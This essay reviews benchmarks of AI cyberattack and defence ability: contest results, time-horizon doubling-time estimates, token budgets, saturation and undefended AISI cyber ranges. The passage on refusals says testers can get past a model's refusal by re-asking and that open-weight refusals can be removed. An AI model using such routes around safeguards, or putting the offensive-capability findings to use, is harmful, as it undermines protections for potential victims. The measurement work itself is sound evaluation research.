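This is good evidence that lenient scoring can make defence look stronger than it is, but the stricter comparison is uneven because the researchers tightened the definition of a successful defence and kept the loosest definition of a successful attack. If an attack had to end in full control to count, defence would be ahead again, by 23.9% to 2.2%. There were also too few matches to show that the two sides are equal. The 95% interval for the difference between how often attackers got in and how often defenders kept the service up runs from 13.6 points in the defenders' favour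 to 22.3 points in the attackers'. People also stepped in during some matches to redirect agents that were stuck.

*CyberDual* (2026), a study of AI attackers against AI code reviewers, proposes a future contest that scores each role separately because the two scores have different denominators. Attackers would be scored on how many valid attacks they produce per task, and reviewers on how many of those attacks get past them.

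Balassone and colleagues used one model throughout, so their matches can't show whether models that are better at attack are also better at defence. For the same reason, the matches can't test the researchers' suggestion that language models suit defence because they are better at recognising patterns than at inventing things.

#### Twelve systems in 466 matches

*网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心, describes CyberArena, a newer contest that does compare models. Researchers at 2077AI, the University of California, Berkeley and other institutions built it, entered twelve combinations of model and agent software, and counted 466 valid matches.

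Each match has three rounds of 20 minutes. Both agents run the same service, and each attacks the opponent's copy while repairing its own. Of the 40 challenges, 14 come from established attack/defence competitions and 26 from publicly known flaws in open-source software. The organisers plant new flags at the start of each round, but patches stay in place, so an attack that worked in the first round may fail in the second. The score gives equal weight to the rounds in which an agent captured a flag, the rounds in which it kept its own, and the availability of its service. An agent that shuts its service down to keep attackers out loses points, because automatic checks test whether the service's normal functions work.

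The researchers used a statistical model to estimate each system's attack and defence ability separately, and the two estimates correlated at 0.85. With twelve systems, the usual 95% interval is wide, from about 0.54 to 0.96. Even so, this is the strongest evidence that attack ability predicts defence ability.

The format may have inflated the correlation, since both agents run the same service and an agent that finds a flaw in the opponent's copy also learns what to fix in its own. In one match, GPT-5.6 Sol captured its opponent's flag after 0.7 minutes, patched its own service at 1.2 minutes, and then tested the patch with its own attack script. Claude Opus 4.8 independently found the same flaw and two variants, but it waited to deploy all three fixes together at 18.9 minutes, long after it had lost the flag. It lost the match because it was slow, even though it was better than its opponent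 at finding the flaws.

Speed generally mattered. In the first round, GPT-5.6 Sol took a median of 2.3 minutes to deploy a patch, while the other systems' medians ranged from 3.9 to 12.3 minutes. After losing a flag, it lost again in the next round 44% of the time, against an average of 62% for the others. Ordinary attack benchmarks don't reward this speed or the judgement to deploy a partial fix early.

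Systems that perform quite differently in live matches can get the same solo attack score. When there was no defender and each system had two attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.3 all solved the same 30 challenges. In the third round of live matches on those challenges, they captured 52%, 37% and 35% of flags respectively. The solo results alone gave no reason to prefer any of them, for attack or for defence.

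The correlation also weakens for particular kinds of flaw. 机器之心 reports that, except in cryptography, a system that was especially good at attacking one type of flaw was not necessarily good at defending against it. Results were also uneven in NeuroGrid, a contest in which 120 AI-assisted teams and 958 human-only teams attempted challenges in nine areas. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026), the AI-assisted teams' advantage varied by a factor of about three between areas. It was largest in secure coding and blockchain, and smallest in general coding and reverse engineering (working out how a program works without its source code).

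Defending a whole network seems less closely related to attacking than patching one service is. Anthropic entered Claude in several competitions in 2025. Claude finished in the top 3% of PicoCTF, a capture-the-flag contest, and solved 19 of 20 challenges in another organised by Hack The Box, but it came sixth of nine teams in a contest to defend networks against live attackers. The opponents differed between contests, so the placings are only weak evidence.

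### Capture-the-flag against log investigation

Defending a service in a contest mostly means finding and fixing flaws in code. Kassianik and colleagues came closest to comparing attack with the work of a security operations centre when they gave the same models Cybench challenges and the Boss of the SOC log questions.

The table shows the 13 models that had the same $2.10 budget per attempt on both tests and did not refuse everything. It uses the later set of GPT-5.6 runs, in which Sol did far better on Cybench.

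| Model | Cybench | Boss of the SOC | Rank on attack | Rank on defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | 81.0% | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.2% | 78.8% | 2 | 4 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 86.4% | 73.0% | 3 | 6= |
| Kimi K3 | 86.3% | 87.1% | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 85.5% | 77.9% | 5 | 5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 76.5% | 67.2% | 6 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | 93.9% | 7 | 1 |
| GLM 5.2 | 73.5% | 68.2% | 8 | 9 |
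| GPT-5.6 Luna | 72.6% | 71.2% | 9 | 8 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 71.8% | 73.0% | 10 | 6= |
| Step 3.7 Flash | 40.2% | 62.1% | 11 | 11 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 35.9% | 41.6% | 12 | 12 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 25.6% | 38.4% | 13 | 13 |

The rank correlation between attack and defence scores is about 0.75 across all 13 models, but much of it comes from the three weakest, which are at the bottom of both lists in the same order. Among the other ten, the correlation is about 0.45, which could easily occur by chance with so few models. The better attacker is also the better defender in 28 of the 45 pairs among those ten, compared with about 22 expected by chance.

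Claude Opus 4.8 shows the most striking reversal, ranking seventh on attack and first on defence. It trailed GPT-5.5 by 19.7 points on Cybench in the researchers' paired comparison and led it by 12.8 points on the log questions. The 95% intervals for both margins exclude zero, although the defence interval only just does, at 0.9 to 27.4 points.

Opus 4.8's lead on defence may not come from skill with logs. Kassianik and colleagues also gave models the questions and the answers to earlier questions in the case, but no logs or tools. Opus 4.8 then scored 74.8% and GPT-5.5 scored 62.1%, so the lead was just as large without the evidence. Opus 4.8 may have memorised more of the answers, or been better at guessing the rest of a case from part of it.

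Scores also changed a lot between runs of the same model. On the log questions, GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 91.4% to 78.8% in ten days, Terra from 92.1% to 77.9% and Luna from 83.7% to 71.2%. The researchers don't know how much of this came from changes at OpenAI's end. With the earlier scores, Terra and Sol would rank second and third on defence. These drops of 12 to 14 points are as large as the gap between first and third place in the table, so the table's order of strong models is only approximate.

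#### Why the defensive curve looked flat

Kassianik and colleagues give DeepSeek v4 Flash as the clearest example of extra spending improving attack scores more than defence scores. It gained about 10 points on Cybench, an attack benchmark, when its budget per attempt rose from $0.80 to $2.10. On Boss of the SOC, a defence benchmark, doubling the budget from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%.

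The researchers calculated the attack figure from one completed run, counting every attempt that had spent more than $0.80 as a failure, but for the defence figure they ran the model a second time under the higher cap. The 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of 4.9 points to a gain of 6.9, so the data don't rule out a useful improvement.

Doubling the spending cap didn't make the model spend more either. DeepSeek v4 Flash spent $43.50 on 93 attempts under the lower cap and $39.29 under the higher one, less than 50 cents an attempt in both cases. A separate limit of 250 messages cut off 8 attempts in the first run and 14 in the second, and a larger budget could not have let those attempts continue.

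Kassianik and colleagues also made a fairer comparison by applying the $0.80 cap to completed runs of both tests. Measuring each model's gain from the extra budget as a share of the points it was missing makes it easier to compare a model that started at 56% with one that started at 91%.

| Model | Attack score, $0.80 to full budget | Share of missing points gained | Defence score, $0.80 to full budget | Share of missing points gained |
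|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% to 94.0% | 30% | 74.1% to 81.0% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% to 74.4% | 42% | 91.3% to 93.9% | 30% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% to 86.3% | 43% | 73.0% to 73.0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | Not comparable (cap of $0.75) | – | 73.8% to 77.8% | 15% |

Claude Opus 4.8's defence score rose little, mostly because it was already near the ceiling. It had only 8.7 points left to gain on defence and gained 30% of them, not much below the 42% of available points it gained on attack. GPT-5.5 gained more points on defence than on attack. A ceiling can't explain the result for DeepSeek v4 Flash, which gained none of its 27 remaining points on defence, even though other models' scores show that those points were attainable.

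Contamination could also flatten a curve, because a model that has memorised an answer needs almost no budget to produce it, and some models earned about half the points from the questions alone. But recall isn't necessary for a high score, since GPT-5.6 Terra earned 18.4% from the questions alone and 92.1% with the logs. The researchers didn't report a questions-only check for either DeepSeek model, so it's unknown whether contamination affected the flattest curve. They also reported no such check for Cybench, whose challenges are public too.

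The third possibility is that the test gave the models too much help. For 23 of the 31 questions, the prompt included answers to earlier questions in the case. An investigator who already knows which account the intruder stole has much less to search for, so a bigger budget helps less. The earlier answers helped some models a lot. Without any logs, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 50.5% to 77.2% when it was given them.

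Models did better on the eight questions without such help. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 96.3% of the points on those questions and 93.4% on the rest, and GPT-5.5 earned 89.7% and 79.5%. However, the eight carry only 1,500 of the 10,300 points, about half as many per question as the others, which suggests that Splunk considered them easier. Removing the earlier answers from the other 23 questions and running them again at several budgets would show whether the help affects scores.

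Kassianik and colleagues' own explanation is that extra budget on defence often goes to more searches after an agent has already missed the crucial piece of evidence. DeepSeek v4 Flash fits this well, as it made 4,450 tool calls against Claude Opus 4.8's 603 and scored 21 points lower. This supports the claim that more searching did not help a model that was looking in the wrong place, which is narrower than the general claim about defence. It is still unclear whether a bigger budget would help an agent that has to reconstruct a whole intrusion from nothing.

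### Why one defensive test gives 94% and another 4%

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 93.9% on Boss of the SOC, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 3.8% on Simbian's threat-hunting benchmark. The models are different versions, but the gap is mainly because the two benchmarks involve very different tasks.

An agent needs only one fact to answer each Boss of the SOC question, and if it answers wrong, it receives a hint and can try again. In Simbian's test, the agent gets no question and must mark every hostile event.

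At the invented company, an agent taking the first kind of test might have to identify the account the intruder used to reach the file server. It could do so from one login record and get full marks. In the second kind, it would have to find every trace of the intruder, including thousands of records from three nights of copying. If it found only that login record, it would score close to zero, although it would have found what an analyst most needs to know.

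A security team needs both skills, because someone has to notice an intruder before anyone can investigate what the intruder did. Neither score measures defensive ability in general, since the very low one is partly due to how the benchmark counts and the very high one is partly due to how much the questions reveal. The gap between these two defensive tests is far larger than any gap between attack and defence in the studies above, except those caused by refusals. An attack score that predicted one of them well could therefore easily fail to predict the other.

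### How far the skill carries over

The studies agree that generally weak models are usually poor at both attack and defence, and that the leading models are usually good at both. This is limited support for using attack tests to predict defence, because a good coding or reasoning test might predict it just as well. None of these studies checked whether attack scores add anything to what a general test would show.

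Attack scores seem to predict defence scores best when the attacker and the defender work on the same flaw in the same code, as in CyberArena. This fits Schneier's view that attack and defence knowledge go together. Attack scores would be a reasonable rough substitute for defence scores when choosing a model to find and repair flaws, although the evidence on particular types of flaw suggests checking any type that matters a lot.

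For work with logs, attack scores can help to rule out very weak models but are a poor way to choose among strong ones. The best attacker in the Kassianik experiment, GPT-5.5, scored almost 13 points lower on the log questions than the model ranked seventh on attack. Ruling out weak attackers can also exclude models that do well on logs. Under a cap of $0.80, GPT-5.4 Mini solved only 29.1% of Cybench and DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1%, yet GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher on the log questions, with 75.2%. A model that attacks badly therefore does not always defend badly, at least when defending means answering guided questions about an old case.

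None of these studies pairs attack tests with tests of alert triage, detection-rule writing, incident response or recovery. For those tasks, either Kumar's claim that defence is a separate skill or Schneier's view could be right. Testing the two claims would mean running the existing benchmarks for triage and detection rules on the dozen or so models that already have comparable attack scores.

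## How the choice of tasks shapes published trend lines

Researchers usually express the speed of AI's progress at hacking as the doubling time of a model's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The software engineer Sean Peters, the safety research firm Lyptus Research and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) have all published doubling times for cybersecurity. All three used attack tasks, and Peters and Lyptus added general command-line exercises at the easy end. None measured triage or any other work that starts from logs, so their figures can't show whether defensive ability is growing faster or slower than attack ability.

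### From test results to a doubling time

METR, a research non-profit, devised the method for software tasks. Peters and Lyptus adopted it, and AISI's version works the same way in outline.

The researchers first give each task a human time. METR has skilled professionals do the task, and if several of them finish it, takes the geometric mean of their times. Where nobody has done a task under a clock, the researchers estimate. Next, each model attempts the tasks, and the researchers record its successes and failures. They then fit an S-shaped (logistic) curve to those results:

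P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^a)

P(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a human time t. The model succeeds half the time on tasks of length h, and the parameter a sets how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. Peters takes the curve from item response theory, which exam designers use to measure students' ability and questions' difficulty on the same scale. He writes it as 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − β))), where θ is ability and β is difficulty. METR's idea was to use human time as the measure of difficulty. Replacing θ with the logarithm of h and β with the logarithm of t gives the first formula.

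The 50% horizon is simply h. For any other success rate p, the horizon is:

h_p = h × ((1 − p) / p)^(1/a)

A hypothetical model with h = 4 hours and a = 1 completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 50% of four-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is one hour and its 50% horizon is four hours. Peters and Lyptus use the 50% horizon as their headline figure and AISI uses the 80% horizon, so AISI would report a shorter horizon for the same model even on identical tests.

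Finally, the researchers plot the horizons of the leading models against their release dates and fit an exponential:

H(m) = H₀ × 2^(m / D)

H₀ is the horizon at the start, m is the number of months since then, and D is the doubling time. On a logarithmic scale this is a straight line with a slope of 1/D.

People often overinterpret time horizons. A researcher who co-wrote the original METR paper points out that a four-hour horizon means a model succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person four hours, not that it can work alone for four hours. The model usually works much faster than the person. The estimates are also rough. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The 80% horizon is not an independent measurement, because it comes from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon.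 A model that improves only on its hardest tasks gets a flatter curve, which can lower its 80% horizon.

An error that doubled every human time would double every horizon but leave the doubling time D unchanged. Only an error that grows with task length changes D. The METR researcher thinks such an error wouldn't much affect the long-run trend, because the task lengths span a factor of about 10,000. But he also reports his colleague Tom Cunningham's objection that most of the longer tasks have no human baseline, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

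Errors in estimated task length distort the recent part of a trend line more than the full line, because the recent part covers fewer doublings. Suppose recorded horizons rise from 15 minutes to 4 hours in 20 months, doubling every 5 months. If the "four-hour" tasks really take people two hours, the horizon doubled only three times, or once every 6.7 months, so the doubling time is a third longer. The same mistake at the end of a 10,000-fold rise would change the doubling time by about 8%.

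### What each series measured

Peters built the first series in mid-2025 as a self-funded hobby project. He combined 552 tasks from five sets. Two of the sets contain 362 shell-command tasks that take a person between one second and four minutes. The other three are CTF sets with tasks that take up to 25 hours. He found that the best models had a 50% horizon of about 6 minutes and that the horizon was doubling roughly every five months.

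Only the 40 Cybench tasks came with recorded human times, which were those of the first solvers. Peters estimated the times for the rest, mostly with help from an AI model, and says he relied on it more for longer tasks. Each model had one attempt per task, with at most 15 or 25 tool calls on the CTF challenges. Peters is nearly certain that some of the tasks were in the models' training data. He decided in advance which models counted as state of the art, so the trend line leaves out o4-mini, a small model that scored slightly higher than the flagship models. He attributes its lead to noise, which is likely with a single attempt per task.

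In a later update, Peters and Jack Payne conceded that all their data on longer tasks came from CTFs, "only a narrow slice of real offensive work". They planned to add CVE-Bench and CyberGym, to run each model several times, and to pay a security expert for better time estimates.

Lyptus appears to have carried out that plan. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 452*, a newsletter on AI research, the Lyptus study used Peters's five benchmark sets plus CVE-Bench and CyberGym. Ten offensive security professionals calibrated the time estimates for 291 tasks. The doubling time was 9.8 months for frontier models since 2019 and 5.7 months for those since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of 3.2 and 3.1 hours, above both fitted lines. Because the benchmarks overlap, the Lyptus series is better seen as a revision of Peters's than as independent confirmation.

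AISI's series is independent, at least in its tasks. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, describes a private suite in which models must identify and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems, using skills such as reverse engineering and web exploitation. Experts completed over a third of the tasks under timed conditions, and the times for the rest are expert estimates. The longest task takes a person 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Models may use at most 2.5 million tokens (the small chunks of text that they read and write) per attempt.

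In November 2025, AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and AISI says it is unclear whether they are a one-off break or the start of a faster trend.

| Series | Success rate | Limit per attempt | Doubling time | Growth over 24 months at that rate |
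|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, models from 2019 to mid-2025 | 50% | 15 or 25 tool calls on CTFs | about 5 months | 28-fold |
| Lyptus, since 2019 | 50% | 2 million tokens | 9.8 months | 5-fold |
| Lyptus, since 2024 | 50% | 2 million tokens | 5.7 months | 19-fold |
| AISI, estimate of November 2025 | 50% and 80% | – | 8 months | 8-fold |
| AISI, estimate of February 2026 | 80% | 2.5 million tokens | 4.7 months | 34-fold |

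The last column is calculated from the doubling times and is not a forecast by any of the three. AISI cautions that its fitted curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law. When it left out one model at a time, its February estimate of the doubling time ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months. Over two years, that range corresponds to between 58-fold and 28-fold growth.

AISI takes some reassurance from METR's software results, which imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024 at the same 80% success rate. The similar doubling times are some evidence that the attack trend isn't just a product of one task suite, although both trends are based largely on the same companies' models.

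### Five months or ten for the same years

The long-run trends from Peters and Lyptus differ by a factor of two, even though both lines start with GPT-2 in 2019 and share five benchmarks. The difference seems to come from the oldest models. Working back from a 6-minute horizon in June 2025 at one doubling every five months gives GPT-2 a horizon of about 0.03 seconds, which is shorter than any task in the test. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a Lyptus chart on which the horizon starts at 30 seconds. A line that starts a thousand times higher and ends at a similar level has to be much flatter. The most likely cause is a change in how Lyptus timed the shortest tasks or scored the oldest models.

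Those early points also depend on shell-command exercises, because Peters gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 a score of zero on every CTF challenge without running them, a choice he considers fair. He describes one of the two exercise sets as less specific to cybersecurity, and defenders need shell commands as much as attackers do. The long-run line therefore starts with general computer skills and ends with exploits, so its slope partly reflects the change in what is measured. The figures since 2024 are a better guide to attack ability.

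The Peters and Lyptus series can't be joined into one trend line, because the human times, the tasks and the limits on each attempt all changed between the two studies. Going from Peters's 6 minutes in June 2025 to Lyptus's 3.2 hours in February 2026 would be five doublings in eight months, or one every 1.6 months. No researcher claims progress that fast. The Lyptus lines avoid this problem because Lyptus tested models from GPT-2 onwards within one study.

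### Attack tasks don't all advance together

Even among attack tasks, the choice of task affects how fast progress looks. In June 2026, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. Only one of them, Microsoft's CTI-REALM, is explicitly defensive, and most of the index measures how well models write exploits. On that index, Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. Much of its lead came from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's simulated networks and a set of smart contracts to steal from.

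Epoch AI found much weaker evidence of a jump in models' ability to find vulnerabilities. It knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding them in source code, so it looked at real discoveries. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to organisations that used Mythos Preview to search their code, so the rise may be due more to spending than to skill. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, used the model, it found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. A trend line based on discovery tasks could easily have shown no jump in the month when the exploit line showed its largest.

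The choice of tasks also affects estimates of how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail closed ones. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on short, self-contained tasks. On simulated network attacks, it matched a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

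### What a defensive line could do to the trend

Suppose attack horizons double every 4.7 months, as in AISI's February estimate, and defensive horizons double every 9 months, an invented figure. After 24 months, attack horizons would have grown about 34-fold and defensive ones about 6-fold.

Now imagine a suite made up of equal numbers of attack and defence tasks at every length, with equally steep success curves for both. If a model's horizons are A for attack and B for defence, it succeeds on half of the combined tasks at length √(A × B), the geometric mean. (With a = 1, the two success rates 1/(1 + t/A) and 1/(1 + t/B) add up to 1 exactly when t² = A × B.) Averaging the two horizons in this way means averaging the growth rates, so if w is the attack share of the suite:

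1 / D = w / D_attack + (1 − w) / D_defence

With w = ½, the combined horizon doubles every 6.2 months and grows about 15-fold in 24 months. An attack-only suite would make AI's overall progress in security look more than twice as large as the mixed suite does, and would overstate progress in defence more than fivefold.

If defence improves faster than attack, the bias is in the opposite direction. The second row of the table shows this case, with the same attack figure and an assumed doubling time of 3 months for defensive horizons. Like the 9, the 3 is an invented number.

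| Assumption about defence | Attack, doubling time and growth | Defence, doubling time and growth | Half-and-half suite, doubling time and growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower than attack | 4.7 months, 34-fold | 9 months, 6-fold | 6.2 months, 15-fold |
| Faster than attack | 4.7 months, 34-fold | 3 months, 256-fold | 3.7 months, 94-fold |

The attack line is identical in both rows, so more attack testing could not show which row is closer to the truth. That would require running several generations of models on defensive tasks with known human completion times. In 2025, Peters mentioned comparing defence and offence horizons as a possible future project, but his later plans with Payne added only attack benchmarks.

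Adding a few defensive tasks to an offensive suite wouldn't change its trend line much. If one benchmark in fifteen were defensive, as in Epoch AI's index, and the suite followed the formula above, the doubling time in the first row would rise only from 4.7 months to 4.9. (Epoch AI's index works differently, so this only illustrates the proportions.) An even split would still mislead a company choosing a model to investigate alerts, since neither skill in the first row improves 15-fold. The result would also depend on the success rate. At 80%, the mixed suite's horizon grows about 12-fold instead of 15-fold if a = 1, because the weaker skill lowers it more. Separate trend lines for offence and defence would be more useful than one combined line.

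There are only weak reasons to guess whether defensive skill is growing as fast as offensive skill, and they point in different directions. Peters's doubling time for attack tasks was not far from the seven months METR had then found for software, although the attack horizon was ten times shorter. If general improvements in the models drive both, defence may be growing at a similar rate from a different starting point. However, the METR researcher notes that developers can train models on any task that can be graded automatically, and that they do so extensively. Exploits are easy to grade, unlike investigations, so developers may be training attack skills harder. I put more weight on the second reason, but neither is a substitute for measuring defensive skill.

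### What a defensive horizon would need

Some defensive work doesn't suit the method. The logistic curve assumes that longer tasks are harder, and METR's researcher warns that horizons don't apply to every set of tasks. On SWE-Lancer, a test built from paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price didn't correlate with a model's success, although price should roughly track an engineer's hours. Triage would probably fit even less well, because eight hours of it may consist of about a hundred separate five-minute decisions, and the hundredth is no harder than the first. Reconstructing a whole intrusion is a better candidate because each finding depends on earlier ones.

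The success rate is a second problem. An attacker who fails half the time can often try again, so a 50% horizon describes a capability an attacker could use. But a team that lets a model dismiss alerts unsupervised needs it to be right nearly every time. METR's researcher estimates that measuring a horizon at 99% reliability would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length. The answer key would also have to be almost free of errors. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

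### Saturation

Saturation flattens the trend line on an ordinary benchmark, but on a horizon chart it makes the estimate grow without bound. When a model completes every task, there are no failures to show where its ability ends, so any sufficiently long horizon fits the data about equally well.

AISI's suite is now too easy for the strongest models. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even under the token cap. GPT-5.5 did so on five of the six, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap. Without the cap, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate horizons. The finding that both models beat the earlier trend looks secure, but the size of their lead depends on six tasks, few of which have timed human baselines. AISI couldn't calculate a meaningful horizon for a stronger model from the same suite.

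Tests can also saturate well below 100%. ExploitGym's developers told Epoch AI that only an estimated 60–70% of its flaws allow an attacker to run code in the default setting. Epoch AI therefore treated 65% as a perfect score, and checked that any ceiling from 50% up gave similar results. Without this correction, a trend line based on raw scores would appear to slow down as models approached the test's limit.

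Adding harder tasks solves the problem, but the old and new parts of the trend line then no longer measure quite the same thing. METR's researcher says that benchmark developers, METR included, mostly write tasks that current models fail but may manage in a year or two. New tasks therefore change the mix. For its open-weight comparison, AISI used 70 of its 96 tasks to compare new results with old ones. It then ran the full suite with a budget twenty times larger and found that each open model still matched the same closed models. This kind of check takes little effort and would be worth asking for whenever a series changes its tasks.

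### Token budgets

The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours when Lyptus allowed it two million tokens per task and 10.5 hours when Lyptus allowed it ten million. On Lyptus's trend, horizons double every 5.7 months, so raising the token limit had the same effect as about ten months of progress.

Lyptus takes this as a sign that it is underestimating the rate of progress, but that doesn't follow from one model's result. If a bigger budget tripled every model's horizon, the whole line would move up and its slope would stay the same. The slope would be steeper only if newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones, which AISI says they do. If a model released two years before GPT-5.3 Codex gained only 1.5-fold from the larger budget (an invented figure), the doubling time over those two years would be about 4.5 months, not 5.7.

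The AI Security Institute (AISI) caps budgets at 2.5 million tokens to keep time horizons measurable and comparable, and acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. Its tests of attacks on simulated networks use up to 100 million tokens. In separate tests, AISI found that models solved about 8% of its narrow cyber tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks needed 50 million. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI produced with the security company Irregular, concludes that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do.

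Low token caps should reduce success most on long tasks, which determine the time horizon. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, the number of tokens an agent needs rises with the time a human needs, following a power law across 78 of AISI's cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. Mythos Preview finished the longest tasks under the cap, so the newest models presumably also need fewer tokens.

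The same article reports that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by testing an exploit, and hardly at all where feedback is missing or late. On a set of medical tasks, all the models levelled off within the standard budget. If the same pattern holds for security, larger budgets will raise trend lines for attack tasks more than those for tasks such as triage, where an agent gets no signal that it has dismissed a real attack. The comparison of attack and log-investigation budgets by Kassianik and colleagues weakly supports this, with GPT-5.5 as an exception.

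Evaluators also have to choose whether to hold tokens or money constant. AISI calculates that, at the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token attack on a simulated network costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could run the second model about 70 times for the price of running the first once. A trend line at constant cost would therefore put cheap models closer to the frontier than one at constant tokens, and it would rise whenever prices fell, even if no model improved.

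### Refusals

Safety training and filters can make a strong model look weak, because benchmarks usually count a refusal as a failure. The Cybench rates published by Kassianik and colleagues let readers separate refusals from ordinary failures across each model's 117 attempts. The GPT-5.6 rows are from the first set of runs, before OpenAI verified the testers' account.

| Model | Solved | Refused | Failed for other reasons |
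|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 110 | 7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 101 | 0 | 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93 | 10 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89 | 5 | 23 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 77 | 39 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11 | 106 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 117 | 0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 solved every attempt they didn't refuse, so their Cybench scores reflect how often the safeguards were triggered. Sol's much higher score in the later runs shows that it could solve far more than the 11 attempts it didn't refuse here. It might not have solved all 117, though, since those 11 may have been easier or less suspicious-looking than the rest.

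A trend line fitted to the first set of runs would show attack ability peaking with GPT-5.5 and then stalling, because a line through the leading models excludes newer ones that score lower. Leaving out refused attempts doesn't fully solve the problem, for the reason just given. The best remedy is for developers to give testers access without the safeguards, and for testers to state which kind of access they had. Failing that, testers can sometimes get past a refusal by asking again. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's narrow tasks, mainly in reverse engineering, and a few repeat attempts got past the refusals.

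Refusals also distort comparisons between kinds of model and kinds of work. Open-weight models refuse less, and users can remove the refusals that remain, so a chart based on ordinary public access would show them overtaking more capable closed models. On the defensive log investigations by Kassianik and colleagues, by contrast, Claude Fable 5 seldom refused and earned 88.4% of the points. As developers tighten their safeguards, trend lines based on public access will fall for attack tasks and stay roughly where they are for defensive ones, so defence will appear to be catching up whether or not it is.

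## What attack tests without active defenders leave out

Most of the attack scores in these trend lines come from tests without active defenders, so nobody notices the agent, disables the account it is using or takes a server offline. A model that sets off every alarm on its way in therefore scores the same as one that gets in unseen. Agents in contests such as CyberArena defend a single service during an attack, but a company has to watch a whole network.

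Cyber ranges simulate networks, which makes them the natural place to add defenders. AISI moved to ranges partly because defenders are hard to add to CTF challenges. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that most CTF challenges run on a few Linux systems that are all visible to each other, contain few false leads and rarely model good monitoring. He said a model's skill at avoiding a monitoring system was "probably the first thing" he would want to check. AISI has since reported results from three ranges, and none of them measures that skill.

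### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones simulates a 32-step intrusion into a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to Digital Today. Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in April 2026, and GPT-5.5 later completed it in 2 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower simulates industrial control systems, the computers that run physical equipment. No model had completed it at that point.

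By May, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. By then, AISI's figure for GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones was 3 of 10. With only ten attempts, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, about 26% to 88% for 6 successes and 7% to 65% for 3, so these counts alone don't establish that Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones.

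AISI described both ranges as "small, undefended enterprise networks" in which the attacker already has a foothold. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that, according to AISI, the ranges lack features including active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off an alert. AISI had also planted a weak route for the models to find. Completing the ranges showed that a model could carry out a long attack without losing track, but it showed little about how the model would do on a network whose owners had tried to close every route. AISI said the evidence didn't show how these abilities would translate against defended, real-world systems.

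### Zero Energy

AISI removed the planted attack route from the design of its third range. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports the results. According to the accompanying technical report, the aim was to test whether models can find and exploit an attack path in a network that has been through threat modelling and a security design review.

The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The models started with a connection to the network but no login, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* lists protections including separate domains for corporate, management and research systems, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and automated endpoint protection (software that blocks hostile activity on individual machines). AISI built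 the range with SpecterOps, a US security company. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the goal.

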